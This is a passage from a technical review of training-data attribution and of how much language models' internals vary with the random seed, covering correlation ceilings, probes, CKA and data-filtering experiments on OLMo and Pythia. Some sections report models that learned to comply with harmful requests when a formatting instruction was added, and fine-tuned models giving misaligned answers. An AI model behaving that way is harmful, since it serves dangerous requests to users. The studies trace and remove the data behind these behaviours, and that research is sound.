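where F(S) is the average over seeds and ε is the deviation of this particular run. Let λ be the variance of ε divided by the variance of F across subsets. If researchers average R runs for each subset, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation they should expect is

ρ_observed = ρ_true / √(1 + λ/R).

A perfect method has ρ_true = 1, so it can score at most 1/√(1 + λ/R). Vary and colleagues measured a median λ of 3.43 for an image classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset, 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and 0.19 for BERT on a question-answering task. With one run per subset, a perfect method can therefore score at most about 0.48 on CIFAR-10, 0.85 on the Wikipedia text and 0.92 on the BERT task. With five runs per subset, the CIFAR-10 maximum rises to 0.77. Spearman correlations differ from Pearson correlations by at most about 0.02 in these experiments.

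A score of 0.40 on CIFAR-10 with one run per subset looks poor but is close to the best possible. The same method's correlation with the seed-averaged outputs would be about 0.84. Correcting for seed noise requires at least two runs per subset, to estimate how much of the variation comes from the seed. With this correction, Vary and colleagues matched the accuracy of the usual five-seed procedure using half to a fifth as many retrainings.

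None of these λ values was measured for a model's internals. An internal measurement could be much noisier than a loss, just as Sellam and colleagues' gender-bias score varied far more between seeds than accuracy did. A low LDS for such a measurement would be hard to interpret until someone had measured its λ.

The LDS has another weakness that matters for web text, where many documents are near-substitutes for each other. It adds up individual scores, and *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that very different effects of data can produce the same individual scores. Suppose documents A and B are copies of each other, C and D are too, and a feature forms only if the model trains on at least one from each pair. By symmetry, all four documents should get the same score, so the predicted sum is the same for any two of them. But a model trained on A and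 C has the feature and a model trained on A and B lacks it, a pattern that no set of additive scores could predict.

### Predicting a distribution of models

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats seed noise, which is usually averaged away, as part of what attribution should predict. Training on the same dataset with different random seeds produces a distribution of models, and hence a distribution of any measurement m. The paper defines the influence of an example as the difference between the distribution of m with the example and the distribution without it. This difference can be measured as a change in the mean or variance, or as the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one distribution would have to move to become the other.

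These definitions can pick out different examples. In a small regression task, removing one data point shifted the average prediction most. Removing its neighbour shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. For images of handwritten digits, retraining confirmed that removing examples chosen to reduce the variance of a measurement did reduce it.

To estimate the new distribution without retraining, they train several models on the full data, use influence functions to calculate how each would shift if the example were missing, and compare the shifted set with the original. They also prove that influence functions can be valid here even if the loss has many minima, which the classical derivation doesn't allow. But the proof assumes that training settles into one of those minima, and pretraining normally stops before that.

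For a claim about internals, variance can matter as much as the mean. Suppose toxicity probes average 80% accuracy under each of two corpora, but range across seeds from 79% to 81% under one and from 60% to 95% under the other. The average effect Δ is zero, yet the choice of corpus affects how reliably the representation forms. Nobody has published a distributional attribution for a language model's internals, and demonstrations of the method so far use very small networks.

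Mlodozeniec and colleagues also reconsider some earlier findings that influence functions poorly predict the effect of removing a single example. Removing one example barely changes the distribution of trained models across random seeds, so variation between seeds can easily hide the effect in any one comparison. The prediction could therefore be right about the distribution even when it doesn't match the retrained model.

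Researchers can also fix the random seed, so that outputs vary only with the data. *MAGIC* (2025) proposes this for questions about one model, such as why a released assistant gave a certain answer. An attribution tested at a single seed supports only claims about that model. To answer questions about the corpus, researchers could average fixed-seed attributions over many seeds.

### Matching activations instead of gradients

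Influence functions need gradients and an approximate Hessian, but the method in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) uses only activations. Xiao and Aranguri tested it by retraining OLMo 2 7B. They studied the model's preference training, which applies DPO to 378,341 pairs of accepted and rejected responses. Before DPO, the model refused harmful requests whether or not they ended in a harmless formatting instruction, such as "no more than 50 words". After DPO, it sometimes complied when the instruction was included, but still refused the same requests without it.

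The method represents the change in behaviour as a vector. For a prompt p, let r₀ be the response from before DPO and r₁ the response from after it. Both responses go through the model from before DPO, and a(p, r) is the average residual stream over the response tokens:

v_behaviour = a(p, r₁) − a(p, r₀).

Each training pair gets a vector in the same way, from its accepted response r⁺ and its rejected response r⁻:

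v_pair = a(p, r⁺) − a(p, r⁻).

The score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. A high score means the pair rewards the same kind of change the model underwent. Xiao and Aranguri averaged the behaviour vector over 150 prompts, then ranked all the pairs by score. Many of the top-ranked pairs contained harmful requests where the accepted response complied and the rejected one refused.

They repeated the DPO stage after removing the top-ranked pairs or swapping the accepted and rejected responses in them. They compared the ranking with a gradient-based method called LESS, a language model's toxicity ratings, and random selection. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses on 120 prompts with 100 responses each. With the data unchanged, 7.63% of responses were harmful.

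| Ranking | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Swap 3,000 | Swap 12,000 | Swap 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| Gradients (LESS) | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Activations | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| Toxicity judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |

Removing 30,000 pairs chosen by activations reduced harmful responses by 63% from the original rate, and swapping them reduced the rate by 78%. Random selection is the fairer comparison, because swapping 30,000 random pairs also lowered the rate, to 4.96%, perhaps by weakening the whole preference signal. Compared with random selection, removal reduced the rate by 57% and swapping by 67%. Swapping also lowered scores on a maths benchmark from 72.5% to about 68%.

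The ranking of the methods is less certain. The confidence intervals come from resampling the prompts, not from repeated training runs. Random removal gave results between 6.67% and 8.18%, with no consistent trend as more pairs were removed, so retraining alone may move the result by a percentage point or more. The gap between 2.86% and 6.67% is probably too large to be explained by retraining alone, but the activation method did worse than both alternatives when only 3,000 pairs were removed. The activation method is clearly cheaper. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a blog version of the work from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives its cost as about $30 for the full dataset, compared with $320 for gradients and $500 for the judge.

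The largest reduction, to a harmful rate of 1.17%, came from the cruder step of leaving out responses written by four over-represented language models, out of the twenty used. Those four wrote about a quarter of the accepted responses, so this step removed far more data than the other tests did. Xiao and Aranguri give no result for leaving out the responses of four random models.

Adding the behaviour vector to the activations of the pre-DPO model produced harmful responses to 29% of the prompts that included a formatting instruction. Like the evil direction in Kowal and colleagues' experiments, the representation therefore seems to have existed before the model was trained on the data being traced. Its source in pretraining remains unknown.

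### When filtering did no better than chance

In the 2026 post *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tried a similar approach on broader behaviours and mostly failed. They started from OLMo 3 7B after midtraining and fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the developers' supervised fine-tuning data. To save compute, they trained only a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights, and left the original weights fixed.

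One study examined seven behaviours that were stronger after fine-tuning: bold formatting, presenting both sides, citing ethical frameworks, politically liberal answers, answers friendly to the Chinese government, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each behaviour, the researchers ranked the training examples using EK-FAC influence functions, a linear probe, activation differences and a language-model judge. They then removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained the model and scored its answers to 100 questions.

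For most behaviours, no method beat random removal. After retraining, the model still told users that their feelings were valid as often as before. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples, or about 50, contain both "valid" and a word like "feeling" or "concern", so a filter that removes 2,500 examples could remove all of them, though a ranking might still miss some.

Refusal was the exception. Filtering reduced it, and training on coding problems alone didn't produce it, but it returned when Rosser and Lee added the top-ranked refusal examples to the coding problems. The other behaviours all appeared after training on coding problems alone, although the use of bold text and the validation of feelings were weaker.

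A removal test needs more than one measurement, because a drop in any behaviour can reflect a drop in general competence. In one case, filtering with a probe seemed to reduce references to ethical frameworks, but the retrained model had barely become an assistant and scored like the original on every behaviour. Even without filtering, this low-compute version of fine-tuning produced usable assistant answers only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the developers' model.

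### Did the ranking methods work at all?

To check their tools, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. A model fine-tuned on this mixture sometimes behaves badly on unrelated topics. Rosser and Lee then removed the 6,000 highest-ranked examples.

| Ranking | Financial examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.72% |
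| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activation differences | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0.00% |

The probe and the judge clearly work when a distinct group of examples causes the behaviour, so faulty tools alone don't explain why they fail on broad behaviours. EK-FAC did little better than chance even in this case. It removed more of the financial advice than activation differences did, but left twice as much misalignment. The examples it removed may have been less harmful, or the two retraining runs may have differed by luck.

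The judge's instructions may have suited this test better than the main one. The judge had to ignore a document's topic and look for indirect signs such as deference and hedging, which have little to do with bold text. The team also tried deleting the bold markers themselves from the training data, but the share of answers with bold text still didn't fall.

That last result may not hold up. One reader replied to the post with a quick replication in which deleting bold from the right part of the data did help. The reader also found bold text in 69% of the starting model's answers, compared with 29% in the original measurement, but warned that the replication could be wrong in subtle ways.

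### Why did one experiment succeed and the other fail?

The amount of data removed can't fully explain the difference between the OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 results. Removing 30,000 pairs, or 8% of the preference data, worked for OLMo 2, while removing 10% mostly failed for OLMo 3.

A more likely explanation is the number of examples that teach the behaviour. The OLMo 2 behaviour came from an identifiable set of pairs that rewarded compliance where the rest of the data rewarded refusal. Broad habits of an assistant probably have thousands of interchangeable sources. If 10,000 of the 25,000 OLMo 3 examples encourage a habit and 500 are enough to establish it, removing the 6,250 top-ranked examples would leave the habit intact even if the ranking were perfect. A 1% sample of the original data was enough to bring out the behaviours, which supports this explanation.

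*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) reports related experiments that predicted how fine-tuning would shift a model's values by projecting the training data onto a direction for each value. Using 1% of a dataset gave similar predictions to using all of it, which suggests that the relevant signal is spread throughout the data. The post also notes that every behaviour has a highest-ranked example and a lowest-ranked one that pushes the other way, so finding a convincing example at the top doesn't explain why the examples promoting the behaviour outweighed those opposing it.

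Rosser and Lee favour another explanation, that fine-tuning elicited most of these behaviours rather than teaching them. OLMo 3's midtraining already includes instructions and reasoning traces, so the model may have learned an assistant persona with all these habits, which almost any fine-tuning data could activate. They tested this by starting from the checkpoint before midtraining and training for four times as long. Filtering then worked somewhat better, especially for the habit of validating feelings, but still less well than they expected. This fits their explanation, but redundancy could also have contributed.

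A researcher who had seen something similar in other experiments suggested in the replies that the features activating a persona are spread across the text in ways people can't interpret. One of the post's authors thought that each document in those experiments might instead lean slightly in the same direction, and that an expert could notice it. The difference matters for filtering, because a good enough judge could find the slight leanings.

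The OLMo 3 tests were also less precise. They used 100 questions per behaviour, compared with 12,000 responses per model for OLMo 2, so they could have missed a modest benefit from filtering. Preference data also lets the activation method compare two responses to the same prompt, whereas ordinary fine-tuning examples don't include such pairs.

### What carries over to pretraining and to internals

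Removal tests on pretraining data are rare and small. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, trained a GPT-2-style model from scratch on 2 million tokens of literature. To attribute a generated sentence, they made one version of the trained model more likely to produce it and another less likely, then ranked the training passages by how differently the two versions predicted them. They then retrained without the top 20, 50 or 100 passages, at most 0.6% of the data. This raised the loss on the generated sentences more than removing passages chosen by three other methods did. The test covered four sentences and measured the model's output, not its internal representations.

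At a larger scale, *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) used small models to score 80 million training examples and trained a 760-million-parameter model on the selected examples, again judging success by performance on test questions. If scores transfer between model sizes, researchers could do the compute-heavy attribution on small models and retrain a large one only once. Even then, the scores may not transfer for an internal measurement, because a small model may not form the same representation.

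Filtering pretraining data can have lasting effects when the target is narrow. In *Deep Ignorance*, the research group EleutherAI removed text related to biological weapons from the pretraining data, then fine-tuned the resulting models on 300 million tokens of papers on the subject. These models still had noticeably less knowledge of the subject than models pretrained on unfiltered data. The team selected the text by topic, without any attribution method, so the result supports filtering out specialised knowledge but provides little evidence that a representation can be traced to specific documents.

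Redundancy should be a bigger problem in pretraining, where millions of documents describe cruelty, politeness or deception. Removing whole categories of text would be a more informative test than removing the top-ranked documents. The control would be to remove a random category of the same size.

Other lessons from fine-tuning may not transfer to pretraining. Fine-tuning starts from a model that already has most of its concepts, so filtering the fine-tuning data can fail to remove a behaviour the model already had. When pretraining starts from random weights, no earlier stage can have supplied the concept. In the replies to the OLMo 3 post, one author agreed that their work isn't relevant to pretraining.

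Chen and colleagues came closest to testing an attribution of internals in pretraining when they retrained small Pythia models, but their test covers two simple types of attention head at a single seed. No published experiment has run a comparable test for a concept's direction. Such a test would rank categories of pretraining text by their influence on the direction, pretrain several small models without the top category and several without a randomly chosen one, then extract the direction again in each model.

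## How much do internals differ when only the random seed changes?

To measure how much the seed matters, researchers have to train models with different seeds and find a way to compare their internals. Separately trained models don't share a coordinate system for their activations, so researchers can't directly apply a toxicity direction or an SAE dictionary from one model to another.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine 70-million-parameter Pythia models trained with different seeds. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on one model's activations reconstructed another's less accurately than always guessing the average activation would. McCann then ran both models on the same batch of text and calculated the rotation that best aligned one set of activation vectors with the other. After this rotation, the same SAE accounted for 85% to 99% of the variance in the second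 model's activations, almost as much as an SAE does on the model it was trained on. The two models' activations apparently had much the same geometric arrangement, but in different orientations.

The fitted rotations were about as far from the identity (no rotation) as random rotations would be. For a rotation R in d dimensions, this distance is √(2d − 2 tr R), where tr R is the sum of R's diagonal entries. A random rotation has a tr R close to zero, so its distance is about √(2d), or 32 for these models' 512 dimensions. The fitted rotations were within 0.1% of this value. A direction copied from one model to another without applying the rotation would therefore be little better than a random direction.

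Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with the claim that a single rotation accounts for nearly all the difference between seeds. The feature directions in two models' separately trained SAEs matched with an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93, apparently without any rotation. If the models differed by a random rotation, their feature directions should too, and the best match among thousands of random directions in 512 dimensions has a cosine of only about 0.2. Explained variance also depends mostly on the few directions along which activations vary most, so a good score could hide mismatches in weaker features. The claim needs independent confirmation, but some kind of alignment is clearly necessary.

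### Comparisons that work without shared coordinates

Comparing probe accuracies doesn't require aligning two models' activations, but it can't show whether the models arrange the same information differently. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which neuroscientists developed to compare patterns of brain activity, reveals more about the arrangement. A researcher runs both models on the same texts, calculates the distance between the activations for every pair of texts within each model, and correlates the two sets of distances. Rotating a model's activations doesn't change these distances, so RSA doesn't require alignment either.

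Attention heads from different seeds can also be compared, because each head's attention scores form a table whose rows and columns are tokens. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compares these tables. Researchers can also try to match individual neurons in the MLP blocks by finding pairs that respond to the same text. Neurons suit matching better than residual stream coordinates because each neuron applies its nonlinear function separately. Rotating the neurons would therefore change the computation, while reordering them does not.

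### How CKA works

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) summarises how similarly two models arrange the same inputs in a single number. Let X hold one model's activations, with a row for each text and a column for each dimension, and let Y hold the other's. After subtracting each column's mean,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator measures how strongly the two models' dimensions vary together, and the denominator adjusts for how much each model's dimensions vary among themselves. The score runs from 0 to 1 and doesn't change if either model's activations are rotated or multiplied by a constant.

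Suppose two models process four texts: toxic English, toxic French, harmless English and harmless French. The first model has one dimension for toxicity, with values (1, 1, −1, −1), and one for language, with values (1, −1, 1, −1). The second has the same toxicity dimension, but its other dimension encodes length, with values (1, −1, −1, 1). The only nonzero entry of XᵀY is 4, from the shared toxicity dimension, so the numerator of CKA is 16. XᵀX and YᵀY are both diagonal, with two entries of 4, so the denominator is √32 · √32 = 32. CKA is therefore 0.5, as we might expect when the models share one of two equally strong dimensions.

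Multiplying the toxicity values by 3 in both models raises CKA to 0.99, because the numerator becomes 36² = 1,296 and the denominator 36² + 4² = 1,312. The models still have nothing in common in their second dimension, but this barely affects the score because toxicity now accounts for most of the variance. Two models can therefore have a high CKA even if they match only in a few high-variance dimensions.

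### High scores by chance

CKA can also be high when two models are unrelated. To measure the chance level, we can shuffle the texts in one model so that its rows no longer correspond to the other's. The average CKA over all possible shuffles is

√(D_X · D_Y) / (n − 1),

where n is the number of texts and D is the participation ratio, a measure of how many dimensions a model's activations effectively use. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal directions, D = (Σλ)²/Σλ². In the first version of the example, both models use two dimensions equally, so D = 2 and the chance level is 2/3. The score of 0.5 was actually below chance. With 1,000 texts and 100 effective dimensions, chance would be only about 0.1.

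*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that this chance level grows with a model's width relative to the number of inputs. Researchers often add a second bias by comparing every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reporting the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 pairs of layers, and the best of 144 chance scores is higher than a typical one. To correct for both biases, Gröger and colleagues repeat the whole comparison, including the choice of the best pair, on many shuffled copies of the inputs. They set the zero point at a high percentile of the shuffled scores and rescale so that perfect agreement still scores 1.

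One hypothesis is that neural networks converge on similar representations as they grow. After this correction, the trend largely disappeared when similarity was measured with CKA. Models of different types still agreed about which inputs are nearest neighbours, a measure with a much lower chance level. If each model lists the k nearest neighbours of each of n inputs, the expected overlap by chance is only k/(n − 1).

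A simpler correction applies to individual pairs of layers. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that a debiased version of CKA averages exactly zero when the inputs are shuffled. But shuffling tests only whether two models have anything in common. Two untrained networks can pass this test because they receive the same words in the same positions, so researchers also need an untrained baseline.

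Even a corrected score is not a reliable guide to function. *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (2026), a study of models of brain recordings, cites 2023 work showing that CKA can change substantially without a corresponding change in what a network does.

### Fifty Pythia runs

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the most extensive public test of how the random seed affects language models trained on ordinary text. It adds nine seeds to the original Pythia run at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, for a total of 50 runs. All the runs use the Pile, a collection of about 300 billion tokens of English text, and each has 154 checkpoints.

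The team trained probes on the models' activations for seven tasks, including parts of speech, coreference, sentiment and topic. The training objective penalised complex probes because they can fit even random activations. The team recorded how well each probe performed and how compactly it could encode the labels compared with a probe on the untrained model. They also measured the angle between the subspaces that the probes used at successive checkpoints.

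All three measurements changed similarly during training across seeds. Probe performance began to improve around step 1,000, rose rapidly until about step 10,000 and then stayed stable for most tasks, except in the smallest models. The subspaces changed most early in training, and by the end the angle between subspaces at successive checkpoints had fallen to about 20 degrees.

Van der Wal and colleagues compared probe scores across seeds and found that the same linguistic information becomes available to about the same degree and at about the same time. They conclude that representations remain similar across seeds, but they calculated angles only between checkpoints of the same run, so their results don't show whether two seeds arrange sentences alike in representation space. The models also disagreed on many individual questions despite similar overall accuracy. On two multiple-choice tests,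 agreement between seeds settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### What set the outlier runs apart

Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters, seeds 3 and 4, ended with unusually low accuracy, and only these two had loss spikes (sudden jumps in the training loss). To study how they went wrong, the team described every checkpoint by statistics of its weights, such as average size and variance, and used a hidden Markov model to sort the checkpoints into five states. Normal runs passed through the states in order. The two outliers entered the third state too early, missed the usual transition to the fourth, and later returned to earlier states.

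The outliers' weight statistics began to diverge long before their accuracy dropped. This could help developers stop a failing run early, but the team needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final accuracy reliably. The time a run spent in each state explained 99% of the variance in final accuracy at 410 million parameters but only 3% at 160 million, where there were no outliers. The method therefore seems to detect failed runs rather than the smaller differences between successful ones.

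If the true outlier rate were two in ten, an experiment with one run on each of two corpora would have a 36% chance of including at least one outlier. Researchers would probably notice a loss spike, but they might not realise that it came from the seed rather than the corpus.

### Is the difference between seeds smaller than the difference between corpora?

Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, compared models across seeds and corpora. Parra trained 25 models with GPT-2's smallest architecture, using five seeds on each of five corpora: simple English stories, Python, C, assembly language and machine code written as text. Every model had the same tokenizer and a limit of about 500 million training tokens. Parra calculated CKA from the models' activations on 243 English sentences. The table gives the average CKA between models trained on the same corpus with different seeds, in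 the upper two-thirds of the network.

| Training corpus | CKA between seeds |
|---|---|
| English stories | 0.90 |
| Machine code | 0.86 |
| C | 0.81 |
| Python | 0.71 |
| Assembly | 0.69 |
| None (random weights) | 0.67 |

The last row shows that a raw score of about 0.7 means little, since untrained models scored 0.67. Untrained networks in this experiment used roughly 60 to 80 effective dimensions, so shuffling alone would give a CKA of about 0.3. The rest presumably comes from the sentences and from features the architecture provides without training. However, the 0.67 comes from a single pair of untrained models.

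Changing the corpus usually made a bigger difference than changing the seed. The average CKA between English and code models was about 0.5, well below the agreement within either group, and Python and machine-code models scored only 0.23. But C and assembly models scored 0.62 with each other, not far below the 0.69 between two assembly models. A researcher who trained only one model per corpus could easily mistake variation between seeds for an effect of training on assembly instead of C.

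The machine-code models show how sensitive CKA is to dominant dimensions. They were almost as similar to one another as the English models were, but their activations on the test sentences used only about three effective dimensions, compared with about 26 for the English models. Similarity across so few dimensions is a much weaker result. The code models might also be more or less similar on code than they were on English sentences. Corpus content wasn't the only difference between the training runs, which ranged from about a third of a pass through the assembly data to nearly seven passes through the Python data.

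### Ten seeds for each training objective

In *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) changed the training objective instead of the corpus. They trained two-layer transformers on a small artificial language, with ten seeds for each of two objectives. One group of models predicted the next token, while the other judged whether sentences were grammatical and received the correct answers as feedback. The team then compared the models using the distances between each model's representations of different inputs.

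Across seeds, the correlation between distances averaged 0.71 in both layers of the prediction models and 0.76 to 0.78 in the feedback models, but between a prediction model and a feedback model it was only about 0.08. The objective had a much larger effect than the seed in this setting, although the two types of model also received somewhat different training inputs.

The team then tested how well each model's internal distances matched brain activity in 102 people learning the same language, and mapped where in the brain each match was strongest. Across seeds, the prediction models' maps had an average correlation of about 0.86, but the feedback models' maps had a correlation of only 0.11 to 0.13, even though the feedback models' internal distances agreed slightly better. A general similarity of 0.7 to 0.8 therefore doesn't guarantee that a more specific analysis will give the same result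 with another seed. The feedback models' match to brain activity may have been so weak that small differences between seeds changed the map.

### What does a correlation of 0.99 between seeds show?

*Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026) trained 254-million-parameter models on formal logic before ordinary English text and compared them with models that started directly on English or first trained on other symbolic data. After 100 billion tokens of English, the logic-trained model had more sharply separated groups of layers, and its middle layers differed from those of the model without any symbolic training. Each condition had only one run, so the random seed could account for some of these differences.

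The team trained each version on 10 billion tokens with three different seeds. For each model, they calculated CKA between every pair of its layers, then compared the resulting tables of layer similarity across seeds. The average correlation between seeds was above 0.99 for every version, and the average difference in CKA was at most 0.02. They didn't calculate CKA directly between models trained with different seeds.

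Nearby layers usually resemble each other more than distant ones, since every layer adds to the same residual stream. Any two trained transformers might therefore have highly correlated tables, even if they arranged the texts quite differently. Comparing the correlation between seeds with the correlation between versions would be more informative. Similarly, the low CKA between the middle layers of the logic-trained and ordinary models would mean more if we knew the CKA between two ordinary models with different seeds.

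### Individual neurons rarely match

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for agreement between individual neurons in five GPT-2 models with the same architecture and data but different seeds. For each neuron in one model, they calculated its correlation with every neuron in the other four over 100 million tokens and kept the best match from each model.

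With tens of thousands of candidates, some pairs will correlate fairly well by chance. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the search after mixing the neurons in each layer of the other models with a random matrix, which acts approximately as a rotation. The mixed activations carry the same information but no longer correspond to individual neurons. A neuron's excess correlation is its average best match among real neurons minus its average best match among the mixtures. They called neurons with an excess above 0.5 universal, but acknowledged that no particular threshold is principled.

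Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized GPT-2 counted as universal, or just over 1%. The share was similar for a 160-million-parameter Pythia model and about 4% for the smallest GPT-2. Many universal neurons have recognisable functions. Some fire on a particular letter, some when the previous token contains a comma, and others throughout medical text. Matching neurons tended to be at similar depths in different models.

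The models could have learned many of the same concepts despite the low percentage. A concept represented by a single neuron in one model could be spread across several in another, leaving none of these neurons with a good individual match. CKA could still be high, because it depends on the overall arrangement of inputs. But a claim about how the corpus affected one particular neuron will usually have no direct equivalent in a second run.

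The few neurons that do match across seeds, called universal neurons, appear to be important. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked them through the training of five models and found that they appear early and become more common. More than 80% of them remained universal at later stages, and disabling them significantly increased the models' prediction loss.

The way structures develop is also similar across seeds overall but differs in some details. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) used susceptibilities to map tokens at different points in training. Four seeds produced very similar overall maps, but one structure formed partly by ejecting tokens from the main group in only two of the four runs.

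### Initial weights or data order?

Most of these experiments can't separate the effect of the initial weights from the effect of data order. In the PolyPythias runs, a new seed changes both the initial weights and the composition of the training batches. The Pythia code shuffles documents before joining them into sequences, so models with different seeds don't train on the same sequences. Yang and Park's study of 278 small transformers is still the clearest attempt to separate the effects, and its results suggest that the combination of weights and order matters more than either alone.

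In a smaller experiment, McCann compared the weights of two-layer transformers that check nested brackets and have about 104,000 parameters. McCann gave four new runs the trained input and output weights of an earlier run and kept them fixed. After alignment, the largest squared difference between the remaining weights fell from about 7.5 to 0.5. Sharing these weights thus removed much of the mismatch, but the models' components still differed in how much they affected the output. However, sharing trained weights is a much stronger constraint than sharing random initial ones.

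The optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, may also affect how much a trained network depends on its initial weights. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers from initial weights of different average sizes. With plain gradient descent at a low learning rate, test accuracy varied by 26.5 percentage points depending on the initial size. With Adam and AdamW, which adjust the step size for each weight, it varied by less than five points.

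Initial weights may matter even though developers commonly train language models with AdamW. Das and colleagues varied the scale of the initial weights and averaged the results over ten random seeds at each scale. Those averages could hide differences between seeds, because two sets of initial weights with the same scale could lead to different internal arrangements and similar accuracy. A direct test would train several language models from the same initial weights with different data orders, and several from different weights with the same order, then measure CKA similarity within each group and compare the two.

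### The largest repeated runs

Researchers appear to have repeated pretraining with different seeds on models of up to 7 billion parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues cite a 2024 project by Madaan and others that trained ten models with the Llama 2 7B architecture, each on 210 billion tokens with a different seed. Madaan's team analysed 21 intermediate checkpoints but did not release them, so other researchers can't compare the models' internals. Published comparisons of internal measurements across many seeds only go up to the 410-million-parameter Pythia models.

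It is uncertain how well results at this size predict those for larger models. In the PolyPythias runs, the probe measurements followed similar paths across model sizes, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.99. Van der Wal and colleagues take this as a sign that small models are informative about large ones, but the only failed runs occurred at the largest size. Tice and colleagues and Minder and colleagues changed the pretraining data of models four to seventeen times larger, and nobody has measured how much the internals of those models vary with the seed.

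## Do probes, dictionaries and steering give stable readings?

Two researchers can examine the same trained model and get different results, because their tools involve randomness and choices by the researcher. If these affect a measurement a lot, an apparent difference between models trained on two corpora may come from the tool. Researchers can check this by repeating the measurement on a saved model, which takes little compute compared with pretraining.

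### How much can a probe learn from words alone?

A linear probe on activations with several thousand dimensions can fit almost any labelling of a few hundred texts, even a random one. Researchers therefore test probes on held-out texts, but a probe can still succeed by memorising words that appear in both the training and test texts.

In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to check whether a probe is memorising labels. A second probe learns a random label for each word, as in Wang and colleagues' estimates of when concepts emerge. The real probe's selectivity is its accuracy minus the second probe's. If the real probe scores 95% and the second scores 90%, selectivity is only 5 points, and memorisation could explain most of the real probe's success.

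*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used a different control, a classifier whose only input is which words a sentence contains. The study fitted probes to 37 checkpoints from the first 36,000 training steps of OLMo-2 1B, or about 76 billion tokens. Each probe had to tell apart the two sentences in closely matched pairs. In the simplest moral pairs, a single loaded word differs, such as "betrayed" and "greeted". In the harder pairs, the moral meaning depends on context. For example, someone lies to protect her brother in one sentence and to humiliate him in the other. The table compares the accuracy of the word-only classifier with the probes' accuracy averaged over all 16 layers.

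| Sentence pairs | Words-only accuracy | Step at which probes reach 70% | Probe accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral, one loaded word | 86% | 1,000 | 96% |
| Sentiment | 80% | 2,000 | 98% |
| Moral, meaning from context | 63% | 5,000 | 77% |
| Syntax | 59% | 6,000 | 77% |

Probes succeed earlier in training, and reach higher final scores, on tasks that are easier to solve from the words alone. Their timing may therefore reflect how well the words predict the answer more than the order in which the model learns concepts.

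To test whether a probe could detect more than individual words, Reblitz-Richardson trained it on three kinds of context-dependent pair and tested it on a fourth, which shared almost none of its distinguishing words with the other three. At the end of OLMo-2's pretraining, the probe got 85% right on average and the words-only classifier got 60%. This is good evidence that the model combines words into a moral meaning, at least for short sentences like these.

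The experiment also shows why an untrained network isn't always a sufficient baseline. On the pairs with one loaded word, probes on the untrained model scored 59%, while the words-only classifier scored 86%. This is probably because averaging a random network's activations over a sentence makes individual words hard to recover from a small dataset. A probe on the trained model could therefore score well above the untrained network by detecting only vocabulary, so researchers need both baselines.

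### Why random features can pass a linear probe

An untrained network with enough dimensions can also do much better than this. A random nonlinear network computes many different functions of its input, and a weighted sum of enough such functions can approximate almost any smooth quantity. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt point out in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) that a probe can therefore be highly accurate whether the property accounts for most of the variation in the activations or is only a weak linear component of a large, curved structure that the probe otherwise ignores.

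To distinguish these cases, they also run the prediction backwards. If f is a vector of activations and z holds the values of the properties, they fit f ≈ Wz + μ and calculate

R²_rev = 1 − E‖f − Wz − μ‖² / E‖f − E[f]‖²,

where E is an average over inputs. This is the share of the variance in the activations that a linear function of the properties explains. Suppose the activations have ten uncorrelated dimensions of equal variance, and one of them is exactly the property. A probe can then recover the property perfectly, but R²_rev is only 0.1.

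Kutluozen and colleagues simulated data with two known properties and compared a random network with networks trained to make those properties linearly readable. With 1,024 features, probes recovered the properties almost perfectly from both the random and the trained networks. The backward score, R²_rev, was about 0.2 for the random network, 0.78 for a trained one and 0.99 for one trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The score therefore depends on training settings as well as on whether the network has learned the properties. Results for six pretrained vision models fell between those expected of a random network and those expected if the properties dominated the activations.

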